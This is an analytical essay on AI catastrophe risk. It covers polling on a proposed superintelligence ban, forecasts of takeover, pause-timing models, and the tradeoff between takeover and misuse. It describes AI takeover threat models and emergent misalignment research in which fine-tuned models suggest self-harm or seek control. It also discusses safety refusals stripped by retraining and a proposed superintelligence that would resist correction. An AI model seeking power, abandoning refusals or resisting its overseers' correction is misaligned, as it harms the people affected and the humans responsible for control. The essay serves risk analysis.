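Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that, according to Common Dreams, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and halt the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The following week, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning of catastrophe, which several current and former AI company employees endorsed.

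The polling firm Data for Progress described the bill to more than 1,300 likely voters. It found 68% in favor and 25% against, with support from 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans. If these figures reflect what voters want, public opinion is not the main obstacle to a pause, even before a disaster.

But the result depends a good deal on the alternatives offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

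When the question offered no alternative, 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That is close to a conditional ban, yet only 21% preferred a ban to standards. Many people apparently want AI companies to prove that their systems are safe, and expect standards to make them do so.

The Data for Progress question asked only whether voters supported or opposed one bill, so we can't infer from its 68% how many would still choose a pause if companies offered strict standards instead, as they probably would after a disaster. A disaster might change these preferences. Makarin and colleagues cite Finnish surveys in which positive views of nuclear power fell from 35% before Chernobyl to 22% after it, while negative views rose from 32% to 44%. If a similar 12 or 13 points moved from mandatory standards to a temporary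 ban in the June poll, the ban would still have less support than the standards.

Even a large majority in polls doesn't guarantee a law, because voters who tell a pollster they want a pause can still care more about prices or jobs when they vote. Other countries' governments have no reason to follow US opinion, so polls of Americans are almost no evidence of whether a restriction would bind China.

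### What existing forecasts imply

Forecasters have rarely estimated how a survivable AI disaster would change the later risk. Carlsmith's estimates in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* come close, because they include a disaster on the way to catastrophe. He gives a 65% chance that people will be able to build advanced, strategically capable AI systems at a reasonable cost by 2070, and an 80% chance that they will then have strong incentives to do so. Given both, he gives a 40% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. If all of that is true, he gives a 65% chance that some systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Multiplying the four estimates gives about a 14% chance of a disaster of that size by 2070.

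Carlsmith then gives a 40% chance that the damage grows into a permanent loss of human power, and a 95% chance that such a loss would count as an existential catastrophe. These estimates bring the overall probability of existential catastrophe down to about 5%. They also imply a 60% chance that, after trillion-dollar damage, humanity keeps control at least until 2070.

A halt can account for some of the 60%, but we can't tell how much from the estimates, because the 60% also covers disasters that don't lead to a halt. People might shut down the systems that caused the damage without restricting any others. The systems might be able to do great harm but not to take over the world, or humanity might lose control only after 2070. Carlsmith stresses that $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far from a loss of human control.

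The 60% also leaves out halts that come earlier. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller incidents before any trillion-dollar one. He puts the fourth estimate no higher than 65% partly because people might respond adequately to these incidents. He thinks sufficiently frightening failures could lead to globally coordinated bans that would otherwise be out of the question. He also warns that people can recognize a problem without solving it, as with climate change, which scientists agreed on decades ago and governments have not stopped.

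In 2022 he raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10% without publishing new figures for each step, so readers can't tell whether he had become less hopeful about the response to a disaster or had come to expect advanced AI sooner. His figures also cover only disasters caused by misaligned AI, so they don't include the chance that a misuse disaster would prevent a takeover.

A disaster could cost $1 trillion and kill very few people, so the 14% is also easy to misread when Hadshar lists it next to forecasts that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity. Carlsmith himself cites an estimate that COVID cost the United States alone $16 trillion, and COVID killed far less than 10% of humanity.

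After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a more direct question in a study of people who disagreed about AI risk. It asked the skeptics to suppose that a series of escalating AI incidents had killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion of damage. Their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.25%. They could still have believed in forestalling, because learning about such incidents would also convince them that AI was more dangerous than they had thought. That could raise their estimate by more than their expectation of a good government response lowered it.

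A forecaster can avoid mixing the two by estimating the political response separately. She should also compare it with what would happen without a disaster, because governments might restrict AI anyway. Cappelen and colleagues think humanity could decide on a ban after public debate alone, or that future AI systems might persuade people to adopt one. Suppose she puts the chance of a lasting restriction that binds both the United States and China at 10% if there is a major AI disaster and at 4% in the same circumstances without one. If a disaster has a 30% chance of happening in time, the possibility of disaster raises the overall chance of such a restriction by 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 percentage points, from 4% to 5.8%.

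## Judging whether a slowdown would lower the later risk

Even if governments restrict AI development for years after a disaster, takeover may not become less likely. The restriction may permanently lower the later risk, only postpone it, or raise it. A forecaster also has to weigh the harm from the disaster itself against any harm the restriction prevents.

### A three-state model

Suppose a world is in one of three states: it has had no AI disaster yet, it has had a survivable disaster, or AI systems have taken over. Takeover can happen with or without an earlier disaster, and is permanent. Before any disaster, the annual hazard is 2% for takeover and 5% for a first survivable disaster.

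Over 20 years, these two hazards add up to 1.4, so 24.7% of worlds are still in the first state at the end. Of the 75.3% that leave it, five sevenths have a disaster first and two sevenths go straight to a takeover. A disaster therefore comes first in 53.8% of worlds, and a takeover with no disaster before it happens in 21.5%. The fate of the 53.8% depends on the takeover hazard after the disaster:

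| Takeover hazard after a disaster | Takeover with no disaster before it | Takeover after a disaster | Total takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 21.5% | 0% | 21.5% |
| 1% a year (halved) | 21.5% | 6.1% | 27.7% |
| 2% a year (unchanged) | 21.5% | 11.4% | 33.0% |
| 4% a year (doubled) | 21.5% | 20.0% | 41.6% |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

To calculate the totals, let *h* be the takeover hazard before a disaster, *d* the disaster hazard and *g* the takeover hazard afterwards. As long as *g* differs from *h* + *d*, the chance that no takeover has happened by time *t* is

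*e*<sup>−(*h*+*d*)*t*</sup> + *d* / (*h* + *d* − *g*) × (*e*<sup>−*gt*</sup> − *e*<sup>−(*h*+*d*)*t*</sup>)

The first term is the probability that neither event has happened. The second adds up, over every possible date for the disaster, the probability that it happens then and no takeover follows. If a disaster halves the hazard, *g* is 0.01 and the two terms are 0.2466 and 0.4768. They sum to 0.7234, so the takeover risk is 27.7%.

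Even if a disaster completely ended the danger of takeover, the takeover risk would still be 21.5%, because that is the chance of a takeover before any disaster. Halving the hazard after a disaster would lower the risk by 5.3 points, while doubling it would raise the risk by 8.6 points. A forecaster who thinks halving and doubling are equally likely should put the takeover risk at 34.6%, slightly higher than if disasters didn't change the hazard. She would have to be at least 62% confident in halving before the possibility of a disaster lowered her estimate.

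The model assumes that the response is immediate and permanent. A slow or temporary response would save less.

### The disaster's own harm

If disasters halve the later hazard, they lower the takeover risk by 5.3 percentage points, but a disaster happens in 53.8% of worlds. The first figure is about a tenth of the second, so the disasters reduce the expected harm only if each is less than about a tenth as bad as a takeover. If a takeover would kill all 8 billion people, a disaster could kill almost 800 million before the harm outweighed the benefit.

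That limit assumes the hazard is certain to halve. With a 70% chance of halving and a 30% chance of doubling, the average benefit falls to 1.1 points and the limit to about 170 million deaths. With even odds there is no benefit, and any disaster makes the expected outcome worse. The limit also depends on how bad a takeover would be. It would be higher for someone who counts the future generations who would never be born, and lower for someone who expects most people to survive under AI rule.

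### Delay and lasting reduction

Suppose all the danger of takeover comes from a 20-year program of AI development, with a hazard of 2% a year while the program runs and none afterwards. The total takeover risk is 33.0%. If a disaster at the start leads to a five-year pause with no hazard, and developers then resume the same program, the risk by year 20 is only 25.9% because they have completed 15 years of the program, but it reaches 33.0% when they finish in year 25.

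A forecast that ended in year 20 would show the pause lowering the risk by seven percentage points, even though the pause had only delayed some takeovers until after that year. If people instead used the five years to make the whole program a quarter less dangerous, the risk would be 25.9% however far ahead the forecast extended. Anyone who claims that a pause lowers the risk should therefore give the figure for a date well after the pause ends.

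Supporters of a slowdown usually expect people to use the extra time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and solve the problems it creates. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), his co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year. Safety researchers could use that time to find better ways of testing and controlling AI, and governments could use it to set up inspections or negotiate treaties, but a slowdown doesn't guarantee that they will.

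### How much a month of delay is worth

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a formula for when a pause helps. A pause stops the step hazard of training stronger models, but the state hazard of running existing ones continues. The cumulative hazard that a short pause saves, per month, is

*mA* − *w*

where *m* is the fraction of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the cumulative hazard still to come, and *w* is the monthly hazard of leaving the current models running. The formula assumes that developers afterwards follow the same path they would have followed without the pause.

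In the paper's main scenario, an 18-month takeoff at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. At the start, *A* is 1.386, *w* is 0.00235 and *m* is 0.086, so a month of delay lowers the total hazard by about 0.117. A 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

However, the paper chose *m* to reproduce the 40%, which comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment about a regime in which outside assessors limit each company's risk, so the figure is not a finding about pauses. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The more informative result is that an early month of pause does about 50 times as much good as harm, so an early pause would still help even if research were much less productive than the paper assumes.

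Late in the takeoff, a pause raises the risk instead of lowering it, because the current models are already dangerous and there is less hazard left to prevent. A pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good if it starts after month 15.9. The cutoff moves to month 16.7 if developers shift their capability research budget to safety, and to month 14.8 if they use all their computing power to serve customers. In the extreme case, a one-month pause at the very end, during which nobody learned anything, would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 86%.

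This matters for forestalling because nobody chooses when a disaster happens. A misuse disaster might come early, when waiting would do little harm. A disaster caused by a powerful misaligned system would probably come later. Freezing development at that point while leaving the same system in use could be worse than doing nothing, so governments would also have to withdraw the dangerous models.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies existential risk, favors a late pause for a different reason. He argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that researchers learn most once they have a nearly finished system to test. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a similar case, in which safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. In that case, the best time to begin a 12-month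 pause is month 9.2, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe. Starting immediately leaves a 30% chance, so a disaster that triggered the pause early would lose little of the pause's value. These calculations assume that the danger ends when the takeoff does, and they leave out what rivals do in the meantime.

Waiting also exposes people to dangers other than takeover. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a student report from 2022, argues that a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats, so delay lowers the total risk only if it reduces the danger from AI faster than the other dangers accumulate. The report guesses that a year of research would lower the risk from AI by one percentage point. It cites estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord of 1 in 1,000 per century for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war and 1 in 30 for one from engineered pandemics.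 Spread evenly over the century, even the pandemic risk is only about 0.03 percentage points a year. On these figures delay is clearly worthwhile. Reversing that conclusion would take an error of a factor of 30, which is possible because the one-point figure is a guess. The pandemic risk during a pause would also be higher than Ord's average if existing models helped terrorists make pathogens.

### Responses that raise the hazard

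Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some, such as a temporary ban becoming permanent, would lose AI's benefits without making takeover more likely, while others would raise the risk of takeover.

A slowdown may not lower the later risk if the work continues somewhere else, either in secret or in countries that take less care. Suppose US companies account for 1.5 percentage points of the 2% takeover hazard and Chinese companies for the other 0.5. A US halt that had no effect on China would cut the hazard to 0.5%. If the Chinese hazard then doubled, because researchers and investors moved there or because the government saw a chance to get ahead, the total would be 1%. If it quadrupled, the total would be back at 2%. An international agreement avoids some of this, but a signatory might cheat. Outsiders also cannot check the safety of secret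 projects or learn from their accidents.

Governments could also exempt national security from a slowdown. Bostrom thinks this would move AI from civilian to military control, with less openness and perhaps less competent alignment work. The people who kept access would find it easier to carry out a coup. In an earlier example, dictatorship had a 10% chance and AI takeover a 20% chance, so the chance of at least one was 28% if they were independent. A restriction that halved the chance of takeover but doubled the chance of dictatorship would leave that figure unchanged.

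Third, governments might respond to an engineered pandemic by building more capable AI as a defense. Such systems could make another pandemic less likely but increase the hazard of AI takeover, especially if officials skipped safety tests because of the emergency.

A pause can also increase later risk. If chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains stronger models, developers may advance unusually fast when the pause ends, and society will have had no chance to adapt to the intermediate systems. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, expect a similar jump in risk after a ban that covers only deployment, since companies could keep doing research and then release much more powerful models all at once.

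*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the same growth in computing power as an advantage. In its scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original schedule using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. Whether the extra computing power helps or harms therefore depends on whether anyone makes developers keep to the old schedule after the pause.

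Bostrom thinks a pause is least troublesome when the leading developer voluntarily uses up its lead over rivals, because such a pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. He worries more about moratoriums that grow out of a broad political movement against AI. A disaster seems more likely to produce a moratorium of this kind than a voluntary pause. But he gives no probabilities for any of these effects, so his list shows only that a response could raise the hazard.

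### The "Climb to Armageddon" argument

Some philosophers have made a more general argument that safety measures can increase the danger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. They think it would be wrong to give it to her, and that the same reasoning applies to AI:

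1. AI is certain to fail at some point. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not adopt safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, because each premise seems defensible but the conclusion is hard to believe. They do not object to sterilizing surgical instruments, since that does not make the instruments more dangerous later. If they are right about AI, the most likely response to a survivable disaster would do harm. Companies would add better filters and monitoring, development would continue, and the next failure would involve a stronger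 system.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider three replies. One, **optimism**, rejects the first premise and holds that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Making disasters rarer isn't enough, because a longer wait for one gives AI more time to become powerful. They answer that every safety measure relies on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or an off switch. They add that safety requires precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI improved safety as fast as it increased the danger, safety would sometimes fall behind by chance, and one such period could be enough for a disaster.

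**Mitigation** is an objection to the second premise. People might limit the damage from an AI failure, just as a net under the climber would make a high fall less harmful. The philosophers reply that limiting damage faces the same obstacles as preventing it, and that nobody can undo deaths. Mitigation could also make the timing of failures more variable, which raises the average damage if damage grows at an increasing rate. If damage equals the square of the year in which AI fails, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. Equal chances of failure in years 5 and 15 give an average of 125, although the average date is the same. But the philosophers concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher and also give her something to grab as she fell, so they might be a good idea.

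**Holism** means considering more than the first failure. A serious failure might teach people more than a minor one, or AI's benefits might outweigh even a final catastrophe. The philosophers call the second claim highly speculative. They answer the first by saying that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. In a footnote they consider a version in which a serious fall ends all climbing forever, whereas a minor one changes nothing. They find this version somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it. It is the same idea as forestalling, in which a worse first failure could lead to a better outcome overall if it makes a ban much more likely.

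### If failure is not certain

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. The fallibility of safety measures shows that some hazard will remain, but not that failure is certain. A constant hazard of 0.01% a year gives about a 1% chance of failure over a century and 39% over 5,000 years. The premise is therefore more plausible over very long periods, but even then the hazard might fall.

Without certainty, we have to multiply the chance of failure by the damage and compare the results. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI would certainly cause a disaster that kills 1 million people, and that with the measure, any disaster would kill 50 million. If the measure reduces the chance of disaster to 1%, the expected number of deaths is 500,000, and the measure is worth adopting. If it reduces the chance only to 10%, the expected number is 5 million, and the measure does harm. Doubting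 the first premise is therefore not enough to refute the argument. The measure has to reduce the chance of failure by a larger factor than it increases the damage.

The damage also has a limit, because once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, further delay cannot increase the number of people it kills. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne note, however, that there may be fates worse than extinction.

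Their example of terrorists shows another weakness. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much worse, because the town is now hit first, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. The philosophers agree that we should save the village. They add that the choice becomes harder if the village's destruction might lead the town to improve its security. Ignoring the city, letting the village be destroyed would save lives on average only if it lowered the chance of losing the town by more than about 7 percentage points.

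The argument doesn't apply to a halt in the same way. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the main safety measure many people propose is to stop developing more powerful AI. Stopping would keep the climber at four feet instead of helping her up, so the third premise would be false. A temporary pause is a less obvious case, but the argument depends on how powerful AI is when it fails, not on the date. If developers resumed the same path after five years and failed at the same point, the pause would have delayed the failure without making it worse.

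### The objection to hoping for disasters

If small disasters can prevent large ones, preventing a small disaster may make a large one more likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine an AI system that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody sees a reason to restrict AI, and a few years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They stress that this does not mean people should let any particular accident happen, since the accident would do real harm and might barely affect the chance of a ban. They recommend that some safety researchers work on accident leveraging, their term for turning accidents into bans.

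Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also see a practical problem in that people would have little reason to trust campaigners who had done nothing to prevent the accident they were now using to argue for a ban. Another is that a useful accident may never happen, because a misaligned system could behave well until it was strong enough to take over.

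Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that their proposal does not support causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. They want people to work hard for a ban after an accident. They acknowledge that this could still make accidents more likely, presumably because the same people would otherwise be working to prevent them. But much of the preparation need not have that effect, because lawyers and diplomats could draft a treaty in advance without taking anyone away from safety research.

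The expected benefit of an additional disaster is also small and easy to cancel. In an earlier example, a major disaster raised the chance of a lasting restriction on both the United States and China from 4% to 10%. If such a restriction eliminated a 33% risk of takeover, the disaster would lower that risk by 6% of 33%, or about 2 points. Doubling the takeover hazard for 20 years would raise the risk from 33% to 55%, so a 9% chance that the disaster did this would cancel the benefit, even before counting the people the disaster killed.

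## When controllable AI trades takeover risk for misuse risk

Misuse requires AI that people can control, and takeover requires AI that they cannot, so developers who make AI easier to control lower the risk of takeover but may raise the risk of misuse. This interaction is called exclusion. Unlike forestalling, it does not depend on a disaster or on how governments respond to one.

### The alignment dilemma

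The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI would by definition try to do what its operators want, whatever that is, and so could give them far more power than any existing technology. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung credit him with this argument and combine it with the older argument that misaligned AI could take over. They call the result the AGI alignment dilemma.

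They don't think the definition of alignment alone settles whether an aligned AGI can be misused, because that depends on whom the AGI is aligned with. An AGI that serves only one company's staff gives no weight to anyone else's interests, but an AGI could also serve everyone whose interests matter morally. They expect this to offer little protection in practice, since people can use the techniques that aligned a system to retrain it for their own purposes.

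Misaligned AGI may also be less dangerous than the dilemma suggests. A system might not seek extreme power if it plans little and acts on rules of thumb from its training, or if its goal has a natural end, such as having fun tonight rather than maximizing pleasure forever. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore call the relation between takeover risk and misuse risk a tradeoff. Other things being equal, more alignment lowers takeover risk and raises misuse risk, but the amounts depend on the technique and on who has access to the system. They add that alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always makes misuse more likely, because it could reduce takeover risk by more than it increases misuse risk.

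### Which techniques make misuse easier

Most developers align their models by training them on feedback. People or other AI models rate a model's answers, and the developer trains it to give answers that get high ratings. The aim is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including terrorists, so preventing misuse depends on harmlessness training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider harmlessness training the weak part. Users keep finding prompts that get around refusals, and a tiny amount of further training can remove them. The inventors of constitutional AI, one of the methods for training on feedback, acknowledged in 2022 that it could make harmful systems easier to train.

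Representation engineering also makes misuse easier, on their account. Researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty or power-seeking, and strengthen or weaken it to change the model's behavior. Someone could use the same method to make the model more dishonest or power-seeking.

The danger from each technique depends on the access it requires. Anyone who can prompt a model can try to get around its refusals. Retraining requires at least a service that lets customers train the model further, and representation engineering requires access to the model's inner workings. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gives everyone all of this access.

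Robustness research need not increase misuse risk. It aims to keep a model's behavior stable in unfamiliar situations and under attack, which gives nobody a new way to steer it. However, a robust system with bad goals is harder to correct, so this work could indirectly raise takeover risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also see promise in AI control, safeguards designed to work even if the model tries to get around them.

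They are most hopeful about governance. They think slowing races between developers, requiring outside assessments before release and making companies liable for harm could each lower one risk, and they see no obvious reason these measures would raise the other. This view is too optimistic about some restrictions, such as a slowdown that exempts national security, which could make a coup easier. They acknowledge that publishing a model's weights involves a tradeoff, because it gives more people a chance to misuse the model but also helps independent safety researchers and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies.

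### The weighted average

Let *c* be the chance that people can control advanced AI, *m* the chance of a misuse catastrophe if they can, and *t* the chance of takeover if they cannot. If the two routes exclude each other completely, the total risk is

*cm* + (1 − *c*)*t*

Suppose *c* is 70%, *m* is 15% and *t* is 40%. Misuse contributes 0.7 × 15% = 10.5% and takeover contributes 0.3 × 40% = 12%, for a total of 22.5%. Simply adding 15% and 40% would give 55%, more than twice the correct figure. That sum is wrong because each estimate applies only to some worlds, and no world faces both dangers.

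The total is a weighted average of *m* and *t*, so it always lies between them. The table shows how it changes as AI becomes easier to control:

| Chance that people can control AI | Misuse | Takeover | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5% | 20% | 27.5% |
| 70% | 10.5% | 12% | 22.5% |
| 90% | 13.5% | 4% | 17.5% |
| 100% | 15% | 0% | 15% |

Raising the chance of control from 70% to 90% cuts the takeover risk by 8 points but the total risk by only 5, because misuse becomes possible in another 20% of worlds, which adds 3 points. Even perfect control leaves a 15% risk from misuse. *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties* calls such dangers, including coups and AI-assisted terrorism, post-alignment risks.

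Better control lowers the total only if *t* is larger than *m*. If misuse had a 50% chance in controllable worlds, the same improvement would raise the total from 47% to 49%.

The table also holds *m* constant, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some techniques make misuse easier for anyone with access to them. If the improvement in control also raised *m* from 15% to 20%, the total risk would be 22%, eliminating almost all of the benefit. If *m* rose above about 20.6%, the total risk would be higher than before the improvement.

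The result also depends on the period considered. Friederich treats misaligned AGI mainly as a danger during the transition to AGI, and aligned AGI as a danger for as long as it exists, since its operators can change or become corrupt. If the 15% covers 20 years and the hazard stays constant after that, *m* would be about 56% over a century. If *t* stayed at 40%, raising the chance of control from 70% to 90% would then increase the total risk from 51% to 54%.

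This is not a strong argument against controllable AI, because there is no particular reason to expect a constant hazard. People who survived the first 20 years could use the time to spread power more widely or build better safeguards. Even so, a short forecast can make control look better than a long one would.

### Partly controlled systems

The formula treats control as all or nothing, but real systems may follow most instructions and ignore others, or obey at first and stop later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think partial alignment could reduce both risks if an AGI would not try to take over but could not be relied on to help with a coup. Partial alignment could also leave both risks in place, since a system might be obedient enough to help with one catastrophic attack and still be misaligned enough to seize power.

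Suppose people can fully control AI in 60% of worlds, partly control it in 20%, and cannot control it in the remaining 20%. If the partly controlled worlds face the full 15% misuse risk and the full 40% takeover risk, independently, their combined risk is 1 − 0.85 × 0.6 = 49%, and the overall risk is 26.8%. If partial control instead reduces misuse risk to 5% and takeover risk to 10% in those worlds, the overall risk is 19.9%. The overall risk was 22.5% when each world faced only one of the two dangers, so partial control could raise or lower it.

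The claim that misuse and takeover exclude each other is more convincing for dictatorship than for mass killing. A terrorist may need an AGI's help only once, to release a virus, while a dictator needs its obedience for years. An AGI is statically aligned if its goals match its operators' goals now, and dynamically aligned if they will keep matching when the operators change their minds. Static alignment might be enough for the terrorist, but a dictator who relied on it could lose control of the AGI after changing plans.

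### Many systems at once

Takeover risk and misuse risk exclude each other only within a single system, and the world may contain many systems. If two developers each have a 70% chance of building an AGI that people can control, and their outcomes are independent, both succeed in 49% of cases, both fail in 9%, and only one succeeds in 42%. If both dangers are present at full strength in the mixed cases, the total risk is 31.5%, not 22.5%.

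The outcomes probably aren't independent, because developers use similar techniques. If the two always succeeded or failed together, the total would be 22.5% again. Obedient systems might also help people defend themselves against an uncontrolled one, which would make the mixed worlds less dangerous than assumed here.

Having several systems increases the overall danger here but makes the tradeoff less severe. One controllable system is enough for misuse, and one uncontrollable system is enough for takeover. If each developer's chance of controlling its AGI rises from 70% to 90%, the chance that at least one AGI escapes control falls from 51% to 19%, while the chance that at least one is controllable rises only from 91% to 99%. Takeover risk falls by 12.8 percentage points and misuse risk rises by 1.2. Total risk falls by about 10 points, twice as much as with a single system.

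Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already develop frontier models separately, so the single-system formula describes the present poorly. It would fit better if one developer got so far ahead that its AGI could stop anyone else from building another.

### Systems that obey only some people

A company might build a model that refuses its customers' dangerous requests but does whatever the chief executive wants. Customers would find it safe, yet the executive could use it to stage a coup. A powerful AI can take over only if nobody can stop it, but misuse is possible if even one person can direct it, so a forecaster has to specify who controls the AI.

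Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that some current models refuse harmful requests even from their own designers. But the designers can retrain the models, a government could force them to do so, and a thief who stole the weights could retrain the models too. Restricting access to a model makes terrorism harder but does much less to prevent a coup by people inside the company or the government.

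The obvious remedy is an AI that won't help anyone seize power, including its owners, and that resists attempts to retrain it on this point. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* notes that such a superintelligence would have to be "incorrigible with respect to protecting liberal democracy", meaning that people could not correct it. If its developers had made a mistake in what they taught it about democracy, they could not fix it, and the system might interpret their attempts as a coup.

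This kind of resistance therefore lowers *m* but may also lower *c*. In the main example, suppose it cut misuse in controllable worlds from 15% to 10%. The total would fall to 19% if the chance of control stayed at 70%. The benefit would disappear if the chance of control fell to about 58%.

### Whether safety training limits both dangers

If training a model to refuse dangerous requests also made it less likely to develop goals of its own, developers could lower both risks at once. The most relevant evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more broadly. As *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) recounts, researchers first saw this after training a model to write insecure code. The model sometimes suggested self-harm or expressed racist and sexist views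 when asked about subjects unrelated to code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested whether refusal training affects this. The experimenters used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had learned to answer every query and had never been trained to refuse harmful ones. It scored 7% on their measure of misalignment because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but showed no general misalignment. When they trained it further on incorrect answers, it became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as refusal-trained models given such training.

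So the model without refusals would have been easy to misuse, but it was not generally misaligned, and refusal training did not protect the other models when their later training was bad. This suggests that refusal training mainly lowers *m* in the formula and does little to raise *c*. But the experiment measured answers to questions, and giving nasty answers is very different from planning a takeover. Refusal training might have a larger or smaller effect in systems that pursue long-term goals.

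*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also describes the loss of refusals and emergent misalignment as related but distinct failures. Even a little harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. The form of misalignment also varies with the data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things.

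Some evidence suggests that different forms of misalignment have a common cause. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports research in which different kinds of bad training data led models towards a shared internal representation of general misalignment. If this holds for more capable systems, developers might be able to suppress many forms of misalignment together. But the same change might not stop a well-behaved model from helping a terrorist who disguised the request.

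One proposed explanation is that narrow training erodes a model's existing safety training by interfering with an internal mechanism that many safe behaviors share. The GPT-4o result counts against a simple version of this, because a model with no refusal training to erode still became misaligned. But that model had received other training in how to behave, which could have eroded. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* concludes that researchers still don't know why narrow training has such broad effects.

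Misuse could also lead to a takeover through emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns that the phenomenon gives bad actors an easy way to make a model broadly misaligned. A saboteur could do this on purpose, but a terrorist could also do it by accident, by retraining a model to help with a weapon and leaving it no longer reliably obedient to anyone. In today's models the result is mostly offensive or harmful advice, but an attempt to misuse an AGI could make it uncontrollable.

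### The order of arrival

A controllable superintelligence could also protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, so it matters which arrives first. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* makes this argument about nanotechnology, which might one day let people build terrible weapons molecule by molecule. If superintelligence arrives first and goes well, it can remove the danger from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology arrives first, humanity has to survive both. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care.

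Suppose superintelligence carries the 22.5% risk from the main example and the other technology carries a 10% risk. If the other technology comes first, the total risk is 10% + 0.9 × 22.5%, or about 30%. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the other danger, the total is 22.5%.

But superintelligence may not protect everyone who survives its arrival. In the main example, 18% of worlds contain an uncontrollable AI that does not take over, and it might not help against other weapons. If those worlds still face the 10% danger, the total risk is 24.3%. A superintelligence that obeys a dictator might also prevent every terrorist attack, but the dictatorship would already be a catastrophe. Bostrom lists serving only a select group as one way superintelligence could go wrong.

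The argument also depends on superintelligence being equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If waiting for the other technology gave researchers time to reduce the 22.5% to less than about 16%, the later date would be safer. Bostrom argued in his later book *Superintelligence* that several more decades of work on controlling AI could make it considerably less risky. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading notes on the book, he judged the danger of remaining in a world without superintelligence to be low compared with the danger of creating it. The notes also include an objection based on the Great Filter, the idea that some obstacle prevents almost all life from spreading through space. If that obstacle is still ahead of us and is not AI, waiting may be more dangerous than it looks.

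The student report *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a guess of 50% for the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have caused an existential catastrophe, and estimates that each year of research lowers this chance by one percentage point. It concludes that delay raises total risk if each year without superintelligence adds more than about one point of risk from other sources, and lowers it otherwise.

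This threshold is too low at the start because it ignores preemption. If a pandemic ends the world before superintelligence arrives, there is a 50% chance that AI would have ended it anyway. A year's delay raises the chance of surviving superintelligence from 50% to 51%, so the delay is worthwhile unless the risk from other dangers exceeds about 2% a year. The threshold falls towards 1% as AI becomes safer and preemption matters less.

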